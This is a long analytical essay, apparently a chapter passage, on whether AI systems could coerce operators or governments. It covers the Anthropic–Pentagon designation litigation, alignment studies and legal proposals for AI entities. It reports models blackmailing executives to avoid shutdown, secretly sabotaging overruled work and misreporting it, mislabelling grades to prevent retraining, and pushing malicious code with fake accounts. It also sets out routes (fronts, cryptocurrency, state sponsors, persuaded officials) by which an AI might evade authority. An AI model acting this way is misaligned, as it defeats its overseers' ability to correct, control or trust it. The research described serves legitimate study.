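Anthropic's other dispute with the government was about how the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, could use its models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts.

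In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, declaring it a "supply chain risk" and keeping it from working with the department, its contractors or any other agency. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

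Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether it would have worked. Anthropic could have argued that its limits were part of its usual terms of sale and that it did not supply an unrestricted Claude.

Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. On 3 March Hegseth formalized the company's designation as a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. Anthropic was the first American company to receive this designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 4 March a senior official sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

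The department's four-page memorandum setting out its case warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The ability to do so would have been a chokepoint, but the evidence indicated that Anthropic lacked it. Once the department or its contractors had installed a model, Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" it, see what users asked it, or enforce its own restrictions by technical means. Anthropic could still withhold future models.

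#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them publicly, and had given it no chance to respond first. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that definition. She accepted that the department could choose any AI supplier.

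On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority read the second law as covering a supplier that openly restricts what its product does, whatever its motives, and so considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had in mind deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that the ruling allows ordinary licence terms to be treated as a security risk.

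The judges disagreed partly because the first law refers to "an adversary" and the second to "any person". They also drew different conclusions from the same events. Lin stressed that officials had praised Anthropic for two years while its restrictions were in place, and threatened it only once the dispute was in the press. The Washington majority, in extracts published in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), answered that Anthropic had spoken publicly about AI safety since its founding without suffering for it, and that the department had acted only after the company rejected a contract term.

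On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the judges to agree because they had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling. The department can therefore still exclude Claude from its supply chain under one law, but Lin's ruling against the wider bans stands unless a higher court overturns it.

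#### A threat that did not win the concession

Hegseth made a clear demand, with a deadline and a serious penalty for refusing. Anthropic refused, and later told the court that dropping the limits would erode the purpose it was founded for. After the government carried out its threat, more than 100 worried business customers contacted the company, and it feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, but it sued rather than drop the limits.

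The government's promise to spare Anthropic if it complied may also have been weak. Its lawyers later argued that the department worried Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance, whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the terms. On that reading, the bargaining arithmetic has a high *b*, the chance that the harm follows even after the target gives way. Anthropic could not have known in February what the lawyers would argue months later, so this probably doesn't explain its refusal. But it shows that a state with authority, agencies and a real penalty can still give a target little reason to comply.

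### When a government cannot afford to switch a system off

How quickly agencies dropped Claude roughly indicates how much they depended on it. The federal personnel office blocked it at once, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. The Defense Department gave itself 180 days, though some of that time may reflect ordinary military procedure. Trump also threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the changeover, which suggests that the government could not easily do without the company.

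In its motion to the Washington court, Anthropic pointed out that the government was contradicting itself by calling the company a risk while requiring up to six more months of its service. In April the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of vital AI technology during a war, and let the designation stand while the case continued. In this case, dependence on AI made the judges more willing to defer to the government rather than to the supplier.

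A government's dependence on an operator could help that operator coerce it. Suppose an AI runs a payment hub, and each day without the hub costs the economy $50 million. If staff can take over within two days, switching the AI off costs $100 million, so the government should refuse a demand for $1 billion. If building a replacement takes 180 days, switching it off costs $9 billion, and the government might pay or leave the AI running while it looked for an alternative. A gradual changeover like the Defense Department's would be risky then, because the AI would keep its access for months after learning that it was being replaced. Claude's developer had no such access during the Defense Department's changeover and had offered to help with it.

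How long a replacement takes depends partly on whether anyone still knows how to do the work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of lost skills among doctors at four Polish clinics that had adopted AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before adoption and 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop, and the doctors could still do the examinations. But staff who have not run a hub by hand for five years could well have lost much more skill.

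The availability of substitutes matters at least as much. Hegseth told Anthropic that his department had many other suppliers, and a hub's operator could likewise replace a misbehaving AI with an earlier version or a competitor's model. This would be harder if the alternatives shared the same fault. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that many institutions can fail together when they rely on the same models. They also argue that people can hand work to AI without losing control, provided they keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. Their analysis is conceptual and doesn't estimate how often these safeguards fail, but it gives a useful list of what an operator would have to lose before an AI became hard to remove.

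The view that a state can always remove an operator fits the law and the June order well, but it predicts timing and cost less well. Britain paid to keep its furnaces running, the Netherlands suspended its order within two months, and the Defense Department planned to keep using, for up to six months, a supplier it had declared a security risk. An AI could make a demand during a delay of that length, but the delay would not be long enough to make anyone believe its promises.

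When a hub spans several countries, a government may lack authority over the parts outside its borders. The allied governments that lost Mythos and Fable in June had no authority to turn them back on, and they would also have had no authority to turn off a harmful model running in the United States. An AI could keep running after one government ordered it shut down if a company in another country continued to operate it, though that company's government could then shut it down.

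## Experiments on what AI models do with the access they are given

An AI that learns that its operator plans to replace it could use its access to resist. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on what models do in that position.

### Blackmail at an invented company

TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave each model control of an email account in a simulated company. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the man in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model's only task was to read the emails and send suitable replies.

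Anthropic tested 16 models in its *Agentic Misalignment* study, according to Willison's blog post of the same name. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's summary, quoted in skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*. Models from other developers sometimes did the same.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up, reproduces some of the reasoning that models wrote before acting. One model, which had the goal of serving American interests, wrote that using the affair as leverage could count as blackmail. It went ahead because it could not serve that goal after a shutdown.

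In Schelling's terms this threat is deterrence, since the executive can comply by leaving the model running. The threat doesn't require a hub. The model's power comes from what it has read, so the case is closer to the panopticon effect than to the chokepoint effect. An AI that handled a hub's payment records could come across many secrets it could use this way.

In a related test where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name, though the rate was still high. Kutasov and colleagues think the model took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. The Next Web (2026) objects that playing an evil AI is not very far from being one. The distinction would hardly matter to the executive, who would get the same email either way.

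### How far the rate has fallen

By May 2026, every Claude model released since October 2025 had scored zero on the test, according to The Next Web.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the reasons given in the training data mattered more than the actions shown. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three tests in which it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations cut the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included more reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

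A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma, worked at least as well. In a separate experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs.

The zero scores are more reassuring for later models than for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. However, the later models' training data may also have included accounts of the well-known test scenario.

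A replication in *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) had similar results. Models from several developers refused to leak secrets to a competitor, and in the blackmail scenario they mostly refused or ran out of space partway through what looked like a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test now needs harder and less public scenarios. Blackmail has almost disappeared from the original test, but Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they have not tested.

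### Interference without a threat

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for such situations. In one simulation, a model runs experiments for an AI laboratory. It has objected to one experiment on ethical grounds, but the project leader has overruled it. The researchers ran this simulation 20 times with each of 12 models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, interfered in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one run it reasoned that if it cancelled the job, the staff would notice and probably restart it. So it secretly made the job ineffective and reported success, but admitted this when the project leader asked direct questions.

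An AI that openly blocked payments at a hub would have the same problem. Secrecy gets round it but gives up any leverage.

Only one of the eleven models, Kimi K2.6, interfered secretly, and it did so once. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team. A model that openly blocks work could bargain by offering to lift the block in return for a change of plan.

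In another experiment, models acting as graders had to judge whether a model had followed its operator's instructions in 18 cases where that model had refused on ethical grounds. When told that the developer would use accurate labels to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its 90 answers. When told that the wrong label would have this effect, it did so in 16.7%.

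A stricter definition of compliance cut the 85.6% figure to 6.7%, mainly because the model then often declined to give a label. Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels, but the researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about. The result suggests that an AI that scores loan applicants or screens payments might distort its scores if it disliked how people would use them.

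Models also helped users do wrong. In a simulated fraud, DeepSeek V4 altered company records to protect the founder in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. In another scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member for their vote. The user would hold the leverage in that case, since the user can make promises and benefit from the vote.

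Lynch and colleagues refined these scenarios, mostly against a few of the models, until they produced failures. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often such failures happen in ordinary use, or of which developer's models are safest.

### When a model suspects a test

The blackmail scenario was deliberately contrived. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The model had access only to email, a colleague had already tried ordinary persuasion and failed, and the chief executive had approved the shutdown. A model trying to avoid shutdown therefore had little left to try except a threat, though it could accept the decision, as a retrained model did. The high blackmail rates in 2025 show that models would blackmail someone under this pressure, but not how often they would face it.

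Low rates are hard to interpret, since a model may behave well because it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before release. In 96% of runs in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

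Anthropic also looked for signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity and published the results in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. In 43% of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that the card gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse.

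If models behave better when they suspect they are being tested, a test can miss a serious problem. Suppose a model never blackmails anyone when it suspects a test but does so half the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, it will blackmail someone in only 2% of them, and a series of 20 runs has a 67% chance of containing no blackmail.

But suspecting a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In the laboratory simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test, and in four of the other eight. There were too few runs to show a difference either way.

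A model may also do more harm if it thinks no real people will suffer. In July 2026, UK AISI gave several models a security exercise on a simulated network but deliberately left them connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The project did not accept the code, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

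Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. Newer models have behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of tests, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

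An agent has also tried to coerce someone outside a test. Lynch and colleagues report that after a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected the agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. By Schelling's logic this was a poor way to bargain, because deleting the article would not make people forget what they had read.

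### Agents that bind themselves by contract

A coercer also has to make promises that others can rely on. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, studied whether AI agents keep their agreements, using a board game called CT-Bench. Two copies of the same model try to cross a four-by-four board of mostly red and blue squares. Each step uses up a chip of the square's colour, but one player starts with 14 red chips and no blue, and the other with 14 blue and no red. Reaching the goal scores 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over. Six models played on 80 boards.

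In the version without contracts, a player can promise to pay for some of the other's steps and then not pay. On average the models broke 32% of these promises, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, a small Chinese model. Sometimes players failed to pay only because they had run out of chips.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a program made the agreed payments automatically, and a player who could not pay scored zero. The two players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 79% of games, up from 61% without a contract.

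Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract at all, with both players finishing in only 46% of games. Another model decided which steps these contracts covered. The players agreed to cover about as many squares as under the automatic contracts, but then made fewer additional trades, often because they thought the contract was enough.

On half the boards, one player could finish alone and the other could not, so the first had the stronger bargaining position. Automatic payment contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The stronger player did better when the contract let the players promise each other points. When that player made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it secured on average 7.4 points more than it promised in return. A strong position seems to have helped only when the contract gave the player a simple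 way to collect points from the other.

The experiment shows that models can negotiate useful agreements when something outside them enforces the terms. An extortionist has no such enforcer, and its victim does not share in any gain. The models were also well behind those of late 2026, and each game was independent, so a player that cheated did not lose future deals. Wyse and colleagues point out that AI agents may lack the stable reputation that makes a promise believable, because people can start and stop them at will. *CoopEval* (2026) is broader, covering four families of mechanisms for sustaining cooperation, four social dilemmas and six models, so contracts can be compared with alternatives such as mediation.

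### The target's side of the threat

The blackmail rate measures how often a model makes a threat. Because the executive is fictional, the rate cannot show whether a real one would give in, believe the model's promise of silence or receive a second demand a month later. CT-Bench has no human players either. In the AISI incident, a real project resisted an AI's pressure, but it could reject the code without losing much.

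A real executive would have other choices. He could admit the affair himself, or shut the model down before it sent anything, which is the defence Schelling recommended against this kind of threat. If he gave in, the model would still have the emails and could still release them, just as ransomware attackers can still release the files they copied after a victim pays.

Researchers could measure these reactions by giving volunteers money to protect and threatening to take most of it unless they handed over a smaller amount. Half would believe the threat came from an AI and half that it came from a person. The researchers would record how many paid, how likely the volunteers thought a second demand was, and how many paid again when it arrived.

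## Legal and economic analysis of bargains made by an AI

In the CT-Bench game, contracts between AI agents worked best when a program made the agreed payments. Outside the game, courts usually enforce contracts, but only those between legal persons, meaning the humans and organisations that can own property, make agreements and sue. AI systems are not legal persons under present law, so an AI that wins a concession has no legal claim to it.

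### Whose promise it is

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, lets two programs make a binding contract even if no human has looked at it. The parties are the people or companies that use the programs. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a passenger about a discount, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

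*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares AI agents with human agents. A human agent may do what the client has asked and whatever else the agent reasonably believes the task requires. If the client allows $100 for a delivery and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50. Human agents who misbehave can also face criminal penalties. An AI agent cannot go to prison, and it has no money of its own, so the loss falls on the client, the seller or the company that supplied the program.

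Suppose an AI agent at a payment hub offers to lift a block on a bank for $1 million. The bank can hardly treat this as the operator's promise, since it has strong reason to doubt that the operator authorised the demand. The bank cannot sue the AI if it pays and the block stays, and the AI cannot sue the bank if the bank agrees to pay later and then refuses. Money in an account or wallet that the AI controls legally belongs to someone else, and a court can order its return. The AI is therefore in the same position as Schelling's contractor without assets.

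Legal personhood would solve only part of this problem. An AI with full contract rights still couldn't sue for a ransom, because courts don't enforce extortion agreements between humans either. It could sue over lawful bargains, such as payment for work, and it could own property that others might seize if it cheated. That property would make its promises more believable, including some that no court would enforce.

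Several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, which also denies personhood to animals and inanimate objects (*Legal Personhood of Potential People*). North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee followed, and legislators have introduced related bills in twelve states altogether (*Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*). Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026)). In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a law under which AI would not be a person and people could not use it to avoid criminal liability (James (2026), *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

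Supporters of these laws want to keep humans accountable, and some have religious reasons. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* argues that the bans are premature and do little for accountability, because courts can already hold several parties responsible for one harm. The bans do not affect ordinary commerce, since a company that makes a contract through software is itself a party to it.

### Which copy made the deal

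Even a court willing to enforce an AI's promise would have to work out which AI had made it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who lets an AI agent speed up his home internet. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the AIs involved has used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility.

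Arbel and colleagues distinguish the problem of thin identity, which is tying each action to a human who can answer for it, from the problem of thick identity. The latter involves identifying a lasting AI agent with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent whose behaviour it should change.

Trusting an AI's own promise requires thick identity, whereas suing a hub's operator requires only thin identity. For example, one copy might promise a bank that it will not block its payments again, and a week later a second copy, with the same training but no memory of the promise, could block them. The harm to the bank would be the same whether the second copy was breaking the promise or was a separate party making its first demand. If the bank cannot tell in advance which copies a promise covers, it should offer little for it.

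An ordinary company avoids the difficulty because it stays bound by its contracts when its managers leave. Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. The law would recognise an action as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's digital certificate, so a new model that took over the certificate would also take over the debts.

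They expect the AIs in charge to guard the certificate carefully, because an AI with different goals could use it to spend the A-corp's money. They also expect badly organised A-corps to run out of money, leaving those that pursue consistent goals and respond to fines. This is a prediction about a market that does not yet exist. The arrangement also works only for actions that need legal recognition, such as signing a loan. An AI could stop a bank's payments without a certificate.

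### Companies with an AI in charge

Delaware, where many American companies have their legal home, is considering something similar. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), by the head of the company Norm Ai and Delaware's secretary of state, describes an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. An AI agent would manage its daily affairs, and the AIC could own property, sue and be sued. The test would last 30 months and exclude banking.

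A human or an ordinary company would be the AIC's only member. The member would receive its profits but would not owe its debts, except after fraud, a wilful violation of law or a failure to give it enough capital. If an AIC with $1 million caused $20 million of damage, a member who had followed the rules would lose the $1 million and the victims would bear the other $19 million. How much victims could recover would therefore depend largely on the minimum capital, which the secretary of state would set.

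The June draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), makes it harder for anyone to plead ignorance by presuming that an AI agent knows every fact it can derive from its training and intends the foreseeable consequences of its acts. Applicants must also swear that they can terminate the agent. The AI would therefore be able to make promises as a company does, but only under a member who takes the profits and can switch it off.

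The proposal has not become law. James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about it on 26 October (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). It was still under consideration in late November, when Quinn raised a question about its transparency (*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026).

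Argentina's government sent Congress a bolder bill on 29 May, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. It would create a "non-human corporation" that needs no human shareholders. But even the most autonomous version would need a human to sign certain acts and a human founder with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, according to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026).

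President Milei argues that a defined legal category would give regulators something to regulate, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez make the same case for Delaware. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replies that taking an accountable human out of a company's decisions creates the kind of gap that company law exists to prevent. Experts quoted in *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (Pessarini, 2026) made a similar complaint in September, when the plan was still a bill. Milei's argument holds for AIs whose owners choose to register, but neither an AI that planned to extort a bank nor its owner would have a reason to do so.

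### Rights, trustees and short deals

Other proposals try to give AIs a reason to cooperate. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Goldstein argue that humans and an AI with different goals each have reason to strike first. They would give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for injuries, so that an AI expecting years of profitable trade would lose something by attacking. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted in Mohseni 2026).

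In the discussion of *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025), a critic objects that property rights could stop developers from retraining an AI without its consent. Nardo's own doubt about such rights is that they will probably come too late to help. Nardo proposes that an AI company sign contracts with several people whom the AI trusts, such as well-known researchers. If the AI behaves as agreed, the company pays these people, and they spend the money as the AI asks. They can sue the company if it doesn't pay, but the AI cannot sue them if they keep the money.

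Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes a foundation with trustees for deals with "schemers", AIs that secretly work against their developers while appearing to cooperate. The developer would donate money to the foundation for a particular AI, which in return would reveal its real aims, report security flaws or stop sabotaging research. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side. To make other copies honour the deal, the developer would train the model on documents about the deal.

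The offer is meant for AIs with less than about a 1% chance of gaining lasting power. If such an AI values complete success at 100, its gamble has an expected value of about 1. A reward it values at 5 is more attractive even if it sees only a 40% chance of receiving it, because the expected value is then 2. An AI with a 30% chance of success would want a reward of more than 75 on the same terms, which is most of what it could hope to seize.

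The AI and the developer would each find it difficult to trust the other. One commenter on Nardo's proposal points out that a developer could fake the contract and every email confirming it. Nardo agrees this is a big problem and thinks an AI with free access to the internet would be harder to fool. But another commenter, Davidmanheim, replies that such an AI would be harder for humans to monitor.

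Stephen Fowler, also commenting on Nardo, fears that this research makes credible blackmail more likely. People who feel obliged to honour deals with AIs may be easier to manipulate, and a system for paying AIs could also pay an extortionist. Redwood Research's trustees could not lawfully make such a payment, because they would have to refuse anything illegal or dangerous. The named individuals in Nardo's scheme would also be free to refuse, which protects the public but gives the AI less reason to trust those individuals.

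Short deals need less trust. Redwood Research recommends paying an AI immediately when it can show at once that it has kept its promise, and Nardo would happily give $100 to a malaria charity at an AI's request as part of a test. Immediate payment works when an AI points out a security flaw that engineers can check the same day, but it works badly for a promise to stop sabotaging research, because a breach could go unnoticed for years.

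### A model of mutual dependence

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on how long AIs will need humans. Mohseni (2026) models this question in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. In the model, humanity and the AI population bargain over one unit of resources. Humans receive a share *x*, and the AI population uses the rest for its own goals.

The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human help. The cost that humans can impose on it if bargaining fails is γ, measured against what the AI could produce with all the resources. An AI with no concern for humans produces in proportion to 1 − *x* if it cooperates, and θ − γ if it doesn't. As long as *x* is large enough to sustain human labour and infrastructure, it therefore gains from a deal only if

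*x* < 1 − θ + γ

Suppose AI makes resources in human hands four times as productive. In Mohseni's formula, humans then need a quarter of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If θ = 0.6 and γ = 0, the AI will accept any human share below 0.4, so a deal that benefits both is possible. If θ = 0.9, it will accept only shares below 0.1, which is less than humans need. If humans can also impose a cost of γ = 0.2, the limit rises to 0.3, which is enough for them. But the AI would be better off without humans and would cooperate only because of the threat.

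Humans may accept a deal that is bad for them. Suppose θ is again 0.6, and human labour and infrastructure need a tenth of the resources. If humans would lose half of their former welfare without a deal, an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would leave them with only about 52% of it, and they would accept because that is still more than 50%.

Mohseni then adds time by letting humans choose, after a first period, whether to stop the development of more capable AI or let it continue. If the present arrangement gives each side 5, and continuing would give humans 3 and the AI 17, humans will stop development. Both would do better if the AI could commit to leaving humans 6 and keeping 14. Fearon's rising state faces the same commitment problem.

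In the model, a binding commitment by the AI prevents every wasteful stop to development. But the commitment must still bind an AI that may later be able to outthink its enforcers, and its terms depend on which side has more bargaining power when they agree to it. Mohseni therefore wants such commitments in place while humans can still stop development. If humans stop an AI merely because it is capable, even an AI with good aims would have a reason to hide its abilities.

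The conclusion that humans lose their leverage depends on assumptions that Mohseni makes explicit. AI has to become more independent as it becomes more capable, and the costs humans can impose have to shrink relative to its output. The first assumption may fail if new tasks for humans keep appearing. The stronger claim, that an AI would eventually need almost perfect concern for human welfare, also requires the AI to have goals that no amount of resources can satisfy. The model has no dates, so it cannot show when any of this would happen.

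Mohseni's model also describes whole populations, and an AI running one payment hub today is in a very different position. It has almost no independence because it needs its operator's computers, and the operator can harm it enormously by switching it off. Another of Mohseni's results suggests that the AI's position is even weaker. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical human groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal. By the same reasoning, an AI that its operator can replace with a similar model has little bargaining power.

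### Four ways round missing authority

An AI that cannot own money or give orders could look for somebody, or something, to do it instead.

| Route | What it supplies from the working list | What is still missing | Who controls whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human or company as front | Part of the ability to promise relief, through property and contracts | Authority over the operator, protection | The front owns the money and can keep it |
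| A state sponsor | Potentially all five items, within the state's reach | Authority over hubs in other countries | The state controls the machines, unless it comes to depend on the AI |
| Cryptocurrency | A way to collect payment and put down a deposit | Authority, power to punish evasion, most protection | Whoever can read the wallet's key |
| A persuaded official | Authority, power to punish evasion and some protection | A promise that outlasts the official's support | The official in law; possibly the AI in practice |

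A front can sign contracts, open a bank account and put up a deposit that would be lost if the AI cheated. The front has no authority over the hub's operator unless it owns the hub, and using one gives the police a person to arrest. The front may also steal from the AI. Someone who earns $10,000 a month as a front while holding $500,000 of the AI's money would need more than four years to earn what they could take today. The AI could keep the balance small or threaten to expose the front, but exposure would probably end the AI's business too.

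Registered companies may offer an AI little more independence. Government Technology reports that Delaware's secretary of state doubts an AI could start an ordinary limited liability company, because of the "human touches" involved. But one firm claims that its agent, Manfred, formed its own company and has a bank account insured by the US government (TradeBytes, *AI agent forms its own company, gets ready to trade crypto*, 2026). Even if this is true, the firm that built and runs Manfred presumably still decides whether it stays switched on.

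A state could supply far more, since it could order its own companies to obey, refuse to arrest anyone and defend the computers running the AI. Its promise of relief would also be worth more than the AI's. But a government that has a copy of a model can retrain, restrict or delete it, which is more control than Somali elders had over the pirates they protected. A foreign government might value the AI mainly as a spy inside another country's hub, and would then use the position to press its own demands. The AI would gain influence over its sponsor only if the sponsor could not easily do without it.

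Cryptocurrency solves the narrower problem of getting paid. An AI can hold a wallet's key without proving its identity to a bank. A program on a blockchain could hold a ransom in escrow and release it once the hub restored service, so the parties would not need a go-between willing to break the law. But the program cannot detect whether a bank's payments are flowing, so both sides must trust somebody to report it.

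Anyone who obtains the private key to an AI's cryptocurrency can take the money. If the AI keeps the key on its operator's servers, the operator may be able to get it and do so, just as the FBI used a private key to seize most of the ransom Colonial Pipeline had paid. An AI that keeps its money safe still has to find people who will accept the money in return for computers, electricity or protection, and who won't report the AI.

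Of the four routes, only persuading an official could produce a lawful order to the hub's operator without a foreign state or a purchase. The campaign group that lobbied against Iran's use of SWIFT is a human precedent. An AI that prepared a regulator's briefings could similarly recommend action against a particular bank, and if the regulator agreed, it would enforce the decision with its fines and inspectors.

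The official can change his mind, and a superior, a court or a newspaper can ask for his reasons. An AI that used false information to influence him would risk discovery each time. The risk is lower if the superior and the court consult the same AI, or if nobody has time to check its work. Even then, the AI could steer the decision, as with automated penalties, but could not bargain over it without revealing itself to the bank.

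### Would human institutions hold?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes an AI's abilities from its power, which depends on what people let it control. It argues that organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and that they usually want to see a system work reliably in minor tasks before they give it important ones. It also argues that limits on access, audits and emergency stops can work even if the AI's aims are bad.

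The four routes support this argument in one respect, because each makes the AI depend on someone who could betray it, cut it off or take over its position. Its abilities may help it find people to depend on, but they don't give it a way to enforce the arrangement in court. The order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 also supports the argument.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the strongest reason to doubt that institutions are safe because they are made of people who can refuse. Anyone who wants to seize power has needed soldiers, officials and technicians, who could withhold their cooperation. If AIs did their jobs, a few leaders could act without that consent. The AIs might openly obey one leader or have a secret loyalty trained into them. The scenario begins with humans who already have power or access, so it is not direct evidence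 that an AI could take control for itself.

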